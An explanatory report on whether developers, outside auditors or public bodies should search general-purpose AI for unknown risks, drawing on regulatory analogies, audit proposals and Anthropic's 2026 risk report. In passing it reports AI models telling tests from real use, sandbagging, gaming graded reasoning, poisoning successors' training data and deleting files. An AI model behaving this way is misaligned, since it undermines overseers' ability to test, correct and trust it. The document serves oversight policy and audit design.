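# Who should look for risks in AI systems that are not yet understood: developers, independent assessors or public bodies

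## Why risks are hard to find when neither the failures nor the tests are known

Searching for unknown risks in artificial intelligence means looking for harmful behaviour that nobody has yet described, often with tests that researchers are still inventing. The search mainly concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. These include chatbots, as well as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision.

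People disagree about whether the company that built a system, an independent organisation or a government agency with its own testers should search it for risks. Part of the disagreement comes from thinking of this work as ordinary product testing, which it resembles less than one might expect.

### What a crash test takes for granted

Ordinary safety testing starts from a named hazard, a measurable limit and an agreed test. American car regulation has all three. The hazard in a frontal crash is the "second collision", when the car stops but the occupant keeps moving and hits the steering wheel or dashboard with their head or chest. In one version of the test in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a car hits a fixed rigid barrier at up to 56 km/h (35 mph) with a belted dummy, the size of an average man, in each outer front seat. Instruments record the first 300 milliseconds after impact.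 A head injury score, computed from the acceleration of the dummy's head over the worst stretch of up to 15 milliseconds, must not exceed 700. The dummy's breastbone must not move more than 63 mm towards the spine.

If two laboratories run this test and get different results, they can compare instruments and work out which of them made a mistake. The tester's honesty and care matter a good deal, but imagination hardly matters.

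Even so, an agreed test covers only the dangers that somebody has put into it. Air bags are a familiar example. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reports that by April 2000 the agency's crash investigators had confirmed 158 deaths caused by air bags, 92 of them among children, against an estimated 5,303 lives saved since 1986. Most of the fatal crashes happened at fairly low speeds, and the victims had all been very close to the bag when it began to inflate. They included infants in rear-facing seats and unbelted children whom hard braking had thrown forward. The compliance test used a dummy of an average-sized man and did not simulate any of these cases.

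NHTSA already had some knowledge of the danger, since its research had dealt with badly positioned occupants before the 1990s, but testing every car for it came later. The 2000 rule drew on what investigators had learned from real crashes. It added dummies of a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and an infant, along with tests in which the air bag goes off while a child dummy rests against the instrument panel.

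### What is missing for general-purpose AI

Testers have identified some AI hazards, such as help with cyberattacks, and have a growing number of tests for them. The crash-test pattern does not work for other hazards, for several reasons.

The first reason is that engineers train a large model instead of writing out what it should do in each situation. They adjust its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until its outputs score well in training, and then experiment to find out what they have made. Several companies publish specifications of how their models ought to behave, but these record intentions, and nobody can check the weights against them the way an inspector checks a machine part against a drawing.

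The uses of AI systems are also open-ended. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that earlier technologies mostly entered specific, well-defined domains, while the most capable AI systems are entering many sectors at once. They add that independent scrutiny of older technologies often began only after major disasters, and they think AI should avoid this pattern. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, notes that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse a system and that people don't agree on which risks are important. Without that agreement, even someone who could measure everything would have no obvious place to set a limit.

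Some failures appear only in rare or novel conditions. During a long session, an agent may use other software, search the internet and ask its user questions, and each step opens further possibilities. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, conclude that a developer may not see every way such a system can fail, however long it watches the system in real use. Brundage and colleagues observe that people have had the least time to study the newest systems, and this applies to the systems' developers too.

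### Checking and discovering

The following terms need definitions because writers in the field use them loosely. A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system goes wrong, including its cause and the conditions that bring it out. For example, "The agent deletes data when an error message suggests a reset and no one has told it which files matter" describes a failure mode that an engineer can do something about, whereas "The agent deleted the customer database" only reports an incident. An *evaluation* is a test or structured investigation of what an AI system can do or tends to do. An *audit* checks a system or a company against a stated claim or standard and ends in a judgement. *Exploratory search* means looking for failures without a fixed list of what to look for.

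An audit needs a standard to check against. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, reports one view that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question, because auditors may be liable for false assurance. Where no agreed standard exists, the agency expects auditors to weigh many factors, and readers then need to know the audit's scope and method to interpret the result.

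Exploratory search has no known requirement to check against, so it has to be done differently. Someone who checks a known requirement should do the same thing every time, write it down, and resist pressure to round a result in the customer's favour. Looking for an unknown risk instead means following up odd results and dropping the plan when it stops producing anything. Long familiarity with the system and a fresh eye both help, but few people have both. Unlike a check, the search has no clear end, and it usually stops because time or money has run out. The organisation best at one of these jobs may therefore not be the best at the other.

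Testing for known risks is easy to confuse with searching for unknown ones because red-teaming can serve either purpose. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for weaknesses, either within a specialist domain or more openly in search of new risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one company's safety framework scored 7% for identifying unknown risks. The company described red-teaming by human experts, but within categories of bad output that it had chosen beforehand, and the graders counted this as testing for known risks.

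Benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models, also almost never address risks that nobody foresaw. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. In this scheme, an "unknown unknown" is a behaviour that nobody foresaw and for which no earlier data exist. The review counted two benchmarks that address this category. The low number is not very surprising, since a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that somebody has to think of.

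Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, and that red teams with little access or few resources often miss flaws. A team's findings also depend on its members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools the model can use.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Testers can, within limits, quantify the failures they have missed. Li and colleagues start from a problem that the statistician I. J. Good treated in 1953. It is like that of a naturalist who has recorded many animals and wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet on the list. The classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals recorded. If 1,000 test sessions with an AI agent turned up 12 failure modes that occurred once each, the chance that the next session would reveal a new one is about 12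 in 1,000.

A developer, however, tests, checks the figure and tests again, rather than fixing the number of sessions in advance. Each check increases the chance of seeing a figure that looks good only by luck. Li and colleagues construct an upper bound that stays valid under this repeated checking. Let R be the probability that the next session contains a failure unlike any recorded so far. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and stops testing once the bound on R drops below ε. With probability at least 1 − α, R is then below ε. If ε is 0.001 and α is 0.05, the developer stops with at least 95% confidence that the next session has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a new kind of failure.

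This method is useful and about as close as anyone comes to measuring the unknown directly, but it depends on conditions that are themselves in dispute. It needs one procedure to recognise a failure when it occurs and another to decide whether the failure is new. A harm that no one has learned to recognise never enters the record, so the estimate looks better than it should. The test sessions must also resemble real use, or differ from it in ways the tester can correct for. The bound limits only how often new failures occur, not how bad they are. For a system that handles a million sessions a day, a bound of one in 1,000 still allows up to a thousand sessions a day with failures of a kind that testing never showed.

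Better searching also helps. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes a system that tests AI assistants on a low-stakes task, answering questions about meetings. The system generates questions and uses an evaluator's scores of the answers to choose its next questions. It found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random probing did. But the searchers had a transcript of each meeting and could compare every answer with what people had actually said. For many of the risks that worry governments, no one has a comparable record to check answers against.

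### Three steps in any assessment

An assessment involves several tasks, which different parties can do. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) separates three steps in its comparison of nine regulated industries: designing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it.

Suppose we want to know whether a coding agent will destroy data without permission. Someone has to design a test, perhaps by building 200 imitation company networks and deciding what counts as permission. Someone has to run the agent in them and keep the logs. Someone then has to decide what to conclude from three deletions in 200 runs, whether the imitation networks were realistic, and whether the product should go on sale. In car safety, the agency designs the test, each manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, and results are judged mostly against the figure of 700. An AI company might reasonably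 run a test that a public body designed and an outside expert interpreted, or the three could divide the work differently.

Exploratory search blurs the division between designing tests and running them, because the results of one test change the next. An assessor who receives only finished results has little chance to pursue a strange one. This is a practical reason why the people who design a search should work closely with those who run it, whoever they are.

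### Levels of access

The risks a tester can find also depend on how much of the system they can see. The usual terms for levels of access come from software security, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes what each level allows a tester to do.

A tester with *black-box access* can only send the system inputs of their choice and study the outputs. This is enough for standard test sets and for many manual attempts to provoke bad behaviour. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it yields evidence about the system itself rather than a description of it.

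*Grey-box access* adds a partial view of the model's internals, and the extent of that view varies. The tester might see the probabilities the model assigned to possible words, some of its internal activity, or the reasoning it wrote before answering.

*White-box access* lets a tester see the model's weights and all its internal activity. The tester can trace which parts of the model produce a behaviour, calculate which changes to an input would do most to cause a failure, and retrain the model slightly to check for dormant dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement that lets an outsider run any of these procedures without being able to copy the weights. They use a separate term, *outside-the-box access*, for knowledge of how the developer made the system: its training data, code, documents and internal test results. A tester with only white-box access lacks this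 knowledge, and so may find a flaw but be unable to trace it to the data or decisions behind it.

A tester's level of access matters more for discovering risks than for checking for known ones. A tester who knows what to look for can often check for it using the model's outputs alone. Casper and colleagues note that anomalous failures, which typical inputs do not bring out, are hard to find this way because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the tester must guess which ones are worth trying. Some sources of risk also lie outside the model. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* includes a company's training plans, deployment decisions, security and governance among the things an auditor can examine.

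### The candidates and the questions between them

The *developer* is the company that trains an AI system and decides whether to release it. An *outside assessor*, or third party, is an organisation that is neither the developer nor the state, such as Apollo Research. A *public tester* is a government body that examines AI systems with its own staff, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

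The choice among developers, independent assessors and public bodies depends on their access, the quality of their tests, their independence and their capacity. Access means how much of the system, and of the company's knowledge about it, each can see. Test quality matters because a badly designed test gives poor results whoever runs it, and some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use. Independence means the tester can report bad news without harming its own interests, which depends on who chooses the tester and who pays. Capacity means having enough skilled people, computing power and time to finish before the next system replaces the one being tested.

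## The case for leaving the search to developers

The case for developers rests mainly on access and capacity. A company that trains a model has white-box access from the first day and knowledge of the data, code and design decisions that outsiders mostly lack. It employs the engineers who built the system, controls the computers that run it and can retrain the model to test a hunch. Nobody else can notice anything odd during training or while only the company's own staff use the model.

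This early period matters more now that companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had no plan to release. Its staff were already using the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Assessors who test only released models would miss it.

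Some failures also begin in the training process, where a tester of the finished model can't see them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes several that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In one, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another, it exposed the model's written reasoning to grading, which could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well.

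Developers can also fix what they find. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside vendors had exploited a flaw to reach models they were not authorized to use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. But the flaw had already been open for several weeks, and the tip came from outside the company.

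### Rules about methods, results and management

The argument for relying on a firm's own knowledge is older than today's AI industry. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) classify rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in.

A *technology-based* rule prescribes a method, such as a particular device or procedure. A *performance-based* rule, such as a crash-test standard, sets a measurable result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. A *management-based* rule requires the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. Usually the firm must also follow the plan and keep records that an inspector can read.

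Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules where prescribing a method and requiring a result would both work poorly. To prescribe a method, the government has to know which method works, which is feasible where firms have similar operations and stable technology. Where firms differ, a single method will cost some of them too much and protect too little at others. A performance-based rule avoids this problem because each firm can choose its own method, but it works only if inspectors can measure the result at a reasonable cost.

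When firms differ and the result is also hard to measure, a firm still knows its own operations better than the government does, so it can work out more cheaply where harm might arise. But it lacks sufficient motive to pay for that work or to share what it learns. A management-based rule requires the firm to do the work and leaves the detailed choices to the people who know the plant.

In meat processing, the US government has made companies look for hazards themselves. Its inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. Hazards also vary between plants, which make everything from ground beef to meat-topped pizza. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore issued rules requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the hazards at every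 stage of production, choose the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point and record whether they kept to it.

### When a firm would rather not look

Coglianese and Lazer also model when a firm will do this work with no rule forcing it to. In their model, the firm makes a plan if the payoff it expects from carrying the plan out is greater than the cost of studying the hazards and making the plan. It learns the actual payoff only after doing the study, and carries the plan out if that payoff is positive.

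If both conditions hold, the government does not need to act. If the study looks too expensive but would pay off, the government only needs to require the study. Massachusetts took this approach with toxic chemicals. Its law required firms to plan reductions but not to make them, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. If the firm would study the problem anyway but would lose money on the remedy, the government must require the remedy. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is the one where both conditions fail, so the government must require both the study and the remedy.

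They give a numerical example that poses a problem for anyone designing a rule about AI. In it, a study has a 10% chance of revealing a change that saves the firm $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing of value. The study's expected value to the firm, E(M), is then $100,000, and the firm will do the study if it costs less than that. If the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the government will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, E(M) drops to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not do the study even if it were free.

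An AI developer has a reason to search less if it expects a bad finding to delay a product. A rule that only requires companies to act on the risks they find could therefore lead them to find fewer. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a duty to act needs to be combined with at least some duty to plan openly.

The food rules have a mixed record. After they took effect, the Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* in its meat and poultry samples about 10% to 60% less often, depending on the product. Between 1996 and 2001, the combined incidence of seven major bacterial food-borne illnesses fell by 23%. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other causes may have contributed.

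Compliance was much worse. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 of those, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. Hazard analysis is the task that corresponds to searching an AI system for unknown risks, and the plants fell short at it even though scientists understood their hazards far better than they understand those of AI.

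### Applying the theory to AI

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that management-based rules suit AI. AI tools differ in their design, training data and uses, all of which keep changing. Their harmful outputs can be too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. Narrow products are an exception. A car's AI-assisted brakes can undergo the same test as any other brakes, but no equivalent test exists for a general-purpose model.

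Under their proposal, a developer would document what its system is for, identify how it might fail, and revise its plans as it learned more. The regulator could require methods such as red-teaming. Requirements would be stricter for systems with a broad range of tasks or a bad record, and the regulator might have to approve the developer's plan.

Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight firms may just "go through the motions", and they want regulators or third parties to do some auditing. In 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a pedestrian at night in Arizona. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing in the dark. So the theory behind the developers' case supports having developers search for risks while someone else checks how they do it.

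### How a developer searches in practice

Some developers had set up a version of this system before any law required it. It starts with a *safety framework*, a published document in which the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and says what it will do when a model reaches them. The company then tests its models against the thresholds. Some companies also write a *risk report*, an argument with evidence about how dangerous their systems are. Managers use the test results and any risk report to decide whether to release a model and what protections to apply.

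Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. A complete rewrite of the framework in February 2026 introduced regular risk reports. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has rules for the reports' contents, publication and external review.

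Anthropic's report of 14 August 2026 is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It deals with three kinds of catastrophic risk: misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here roughly means that a model's internal processing tends towards conduct that a reasonable and fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles the company gave it.

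The test results were less than decisive. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Anthropic's Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, with wide error bars. The gap was larger, 62.8% against 50.3%, on a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. The company had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2. It also acknowledged, Axios reported, that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in the models.

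Much of the conclusion therefore depends on the written argument. As thezvi sets it out, Anthropic divides the danger from misalignment into three parts:

- misalignment it already knows about;
- severe unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of inputs;
- severe unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, which testing could plausibly miss.

The risk from each part is the product of three quantities:

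risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

Anthropic judges the expected harm from known misalignment to be low and finds it very unlikely that a severe, widespread problem has escaped notice. It also considers the expected harm from misalignment that depends on circumstances to be low, but with less confidence. Dividing the question this way is sensible, but it does not supply the numbers, and thezvi finds little support for the last judgement beyond the company's own experience. Anthropic also worked from a list of eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Thezvi objects that arguments against those eight are little evidence against a route nobody listed.

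Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, citing recent incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It raised the rating to reflect its uncertainty, though it said its arguments probably still supported the older one.

The same report gives an example of a company discovering an unknown risk in its own operations. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody reviewing the logs would have noticed the gap.

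Once Anthropic knew of the gap, it had a Claude model check every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and most of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. An outsider could hardly have done this review without the company's raw transcripts.

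But the gap had lasted eleven months, and Anthropic had published its first risk report during that time. That report, published in February, did not treat the contractor platforms as a source of risk. In August the company revised its assessment from very low to low and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems existed. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, also criticized the February report, judging that its section on AI research did not adequately support its conclusion.

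### What the law and the White House ask for

GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

SB 53 became law in 2025. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, written shortly before the final vote, describes a bill centred on transparency. The bill would require large developers to publish their safety policies and model cards (documents describing a model), and would give whistleblowers more protection. Legislators had already dropped the most disputed part of an earlier bill, which would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Late in the process they also removed third-party audits of whether developers kept their safety promises. Transformer observed that without the audits, catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up.

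In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a law like this can push companies to plan. It does much less to make them follow the plan, because the penalty they expect depends on their chance of being caught.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises it as four layers of control. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and to prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from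 the internal team and the auditor.

The president called this "self-policing", which is a fair description. Under the accord, the external auditor checks whether the company's controls operate properly, and any exploratory search is left to the company.

CNA (2026) lists the signatories as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Administration officials met them on 3 December and set deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

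The accord sets no legal penalty for missing these dates and says only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". Coglianese and Lazer's model suggests that such an arrangement works best for companies that already have enough reason of their own to search and act on the results.

### The objection that the searcher profits from finding nothing

A developer that finds a serious risk may have to delay a product, pay for protections or explain itself to customers. If it finds nothing, it can go ahead. This can distort a search even without deliberate dishonesty, because managers can fund fewer testers or accept the first reassuring explanation of a strange result. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same difficulty in food safety. The hazards that only a firm's own experts can detect are often also the ones it has the best opportunity to hide.

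Defenders of developer-led search reply that companies face other pressures, including liability. Even without a special rule on catastrophic harm, people can sue, and Transformer notes that published safety policies could help a court decide what counts as reasonable care. Liability is a real incentive, but it works only if someone can trace the harm to its source. Coglianese and Lazer point out that contaminated food is hard to trace to a particular plant, so food companies invest too little in safety even though poisoning customers hurts their business. A cyberattack that passed through several AI tools could also be hard to trace.

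Concern for reputation probably has more effect at present. In August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, so companies do sometimes act on their own bad news even when this sets them back. Anthropic's disclosures about its contractor platforms are also some evidence for leaving the search to developers. Thezvi, initially sceptical of risk reports, was won over by how much alarming information the company had chosen to reveal. But this pressure is uneven. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and a company that discloses less may look safer.

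Readers of a risk report also can't judge what the company left out. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model compare a draft of the August report with internal messages, documents and code. The model's review described the draft as largely faithful, but criticised the company for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident redacted.

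Whistleblower protection addresses concealment more directly. Anthropic (2026) expanded its internal policy against retaliation in February, adding ways to report violations of its framework and to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Employees can see things that no published report contains. But they can report only what they or their colleagues have noticed, so whistleblower protection does little about a hazard that nobody at the company looked for.

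Public commitments are supposed to bind a company before it knows what a test will show, but the company writes the thresholds and can rewrite them. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. In May 2026 it revised the threshold to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the danger more closely, and there may well be a good technical case for it. But in August it reported that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold, so they might have met the old one.

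An earlier change attracted similar criticism. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model under third-level protections without keeping that promise in its original form. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, that its current policy did define ability thresholds for the fourth level, and that changes needed the board's approval. It had also published a marked-up copy of the change, which made the retreat visible but did not prevent it. After the larger rewrite of February 2026, thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions.

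Some flexibility is unavoidable while the science is this young, because a company that could never relax a threshold would have good reason to set it loosely. Thezvi accepts this but wants changes to be much harder to make, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He expects companies to reword a threshold if the model that crossed it seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't. That would be reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on the company's judgement, which the thresholds were meant to constrain.

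Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it set up to hold the company to account, to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust did not request a review for the August report.

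## The case for independent outside assessors

Supporters of outside assessment want external review to be routine rather than left to the discretion of a company's trustees. They argue mainly that an assessor with no product to launch has less reason to overlook a problem. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer's own safety team can come under pressure to sign off in time for a planned release. Outside assessors can also come under pressure, especially if they hope for more work from the same developer, but reporting a problem would not delay a product of their own.

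Even a developer that wants to find problems has a limited view of its own systems. People who have worked together for years tend to share assumptions and sometimes keep their doubts to themselves. Outsiders bring different training and methods, which is important in the search for unknown risks because they may think of a failure mode that nobody on the team considered. Brundage and colleagues point to penetration testing, in which a company has specialists try to break into its computer systems. Good penetration testers look for unexpected routes and combine several small weaknesses into a serious one, then help the company fix what they found.

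An outside assessor can also compare companies. An assessor who finds a strange failure at one developer can look for it at the next, while developers' own staff rarely see each other's systems from the inside. A company that discloses less may look safer, and comparison helps correct for this. Without comparison, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions.

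Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model. They also prefer not to give one institution all the power over AI oversight. They would therefore have private organisations carry out most audits, while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent work.

### What a frontier AI audit examines

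Brundage and colleagues published the most detailed plan for such a system in January 2026. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all developers of the most capable AI. His co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess AI systems. They know the work well, but their organisations could gain from a rule requiring audits.

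They define *frontier AI auditing* as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors must have deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available.

Verification means confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company used in training. The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk:

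- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model;
- harms that arise from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence.

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm. This is a reasonable check, but it can't show that the list covers unknown risks, because the database contains only incidents that somebody has noticed and reported.

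The plan's most distinctive feature is that auditors examine the whole company. An auditor can be right about one model but badly wrong about the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways to make one.

An auditor may examine the flagship product and overlook riskier systems, such as internal research models or versions built for particular customers. An audit of the public product alone could miss a problem like the gap in Anthropic's contractor platforms, where safety classifiers did not run for eleven months.

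An audit can also go out of date when a company leaves a model unchanged but gives it a new tool, relaxes a filter or sends some users' requests to a different model. Components that seem safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry out a harmful plan as part of an agent that works in many small steps. And a company may protect its public service well but guard the model's weights poorly, so that a thief who copies the weights can run the model without those protections.

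Auditors should therefore study together a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and how that hardware is used, and the way the company makes decisions. The hardware matters partly because unexplained use of computing power may point to a training run the auditor does not know about. Interviews with staff may reveal a habit of cutting corners that no test of a model would detect.

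### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) so that readers can tell what an auditor checked and what they took on trust.

AAL-1 gives limited assurance about one system after weeks, or at most a few months, of work. The auditor has black-box access to several versions of the model, plus a few extras, such as the model's written reasoning and the ability to switch off its safety filters. The company supplies some documents and written statements about its training process. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, does some red-teaming and interviews key staff about who is responsible for what. These checks can reveal abilities that standard methods bring out and obvious gaps between the company's policy and its documents. They are likely to miss abilities that take skill to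 draw out, and they offer little protection against concealment because the auditor mostly believes what the company says. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The auditor gets grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of the company's computing use, and unredacted *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They repeat some of the company's own evaluations, interview staff in several departments, and confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. They also check for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The audit should catch sloppy work and selective reporting of favourable results. It can still miss problems in parts of the company the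 auditor did not sample, and it depends on the company not actively deceiving the auditor.

At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for several years, with white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Automated tools monitor the models for changes in behaviour and for undisclosed training. Auditors can read internal messages about safety and review major decisions while the company is making them. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. These conditions should expose most concealment, though a sophisticated fraud could still succeed by tampering with the monitoring.

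AAL-4 assumes that a well-resourced company is trying to cheat. It requires records that nobody can alter unnoticed, physical checks on hardware, unannounced inspections and several audit teams that do not depend on one another. Employees could earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues envisage uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

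They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-2 will become practical by mid-2026. With heavy investment, AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the highest levels. These are small expenses for a company that spends billions on AI each year. Skilled people and access will probably be harder to get than money.

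The levels mainly describe how well an auditor can rule out error and deception about what a company knows and does, not how likely an audit is to discover a failure mode that nobody knows about. Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best available methods for making models behave as intended. If an honest company and a thorough auditor rely on the same method, both may miss its flaws.

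But deeper access helps with exploratory search, and the plan allows some exploration. Auditors would follow a standard process, but they could choose their own methods and widen an audit if they found something odd. Brundage and colleagues also want loosely structured red-teaming to continue, because it can reveal problems that a standard procedure would miss.

### Access and continuous monitoring

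The plan makes heavy demands on developers. Auditors need the access to the model that each level requires, as well as versions of it without the usual safeguards so that they can estimate the worst case. They should also see incident reports, meeting notes and internal risk assessments, and have enough computing power to run their tests.

Companies have legitimate reasons to worry that an auditor could leak a trade secret, expose the model to theft, or carry ideas from one developer to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that other industries use for confidential material, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices. Secure testing environments should also prevent the developer from watching the tests, since a company that knows the questions could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software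 that protects both sides, but only on small systems outside normal use.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company could get a clean report by withholding evidence of problems.

Monitoring has to continue after the audit because AI systems change so often. Under the plan, things that change faster are checked more often. An auditor might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and look again at its systems after a new release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the behaviour of the public service. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if they changed. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change should count,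 and a rule triggered by every small update would soon overwhelm the auditors.

### Assessors who stay inside the company

An *embedded evaluator* is an assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law placing independent evaluators in AI companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also proposed independent safety tests and government power to block unsafe models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would embed government evaluators instead.

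An outside evaluator embedded in a company is better placed to do exploratory search than an auditor who visits for a few weeks. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a model behaved strangely during training, the embedded evaluator can ask to see the logs that afternoon. A visiting auditor may never hear about it, or may hear only months later, after the company has replaced the model. An embedded evaluator can also examine systems that the company uses internally and never releases.

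An outside evaluator who spends every day with a company's staff may come to share the assumptions they were supposed to question. Limiting evaluators' terms and making them wait before taking a job at the company would help, although Brundage and colleagues warn that long waiting periods could exclude too many of the few qualified people. Evaluators also need a right to report outside the company, because the public would benefit little from their employee-like access if they had to keep their findings confidential.

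### A market in licensed verifiers

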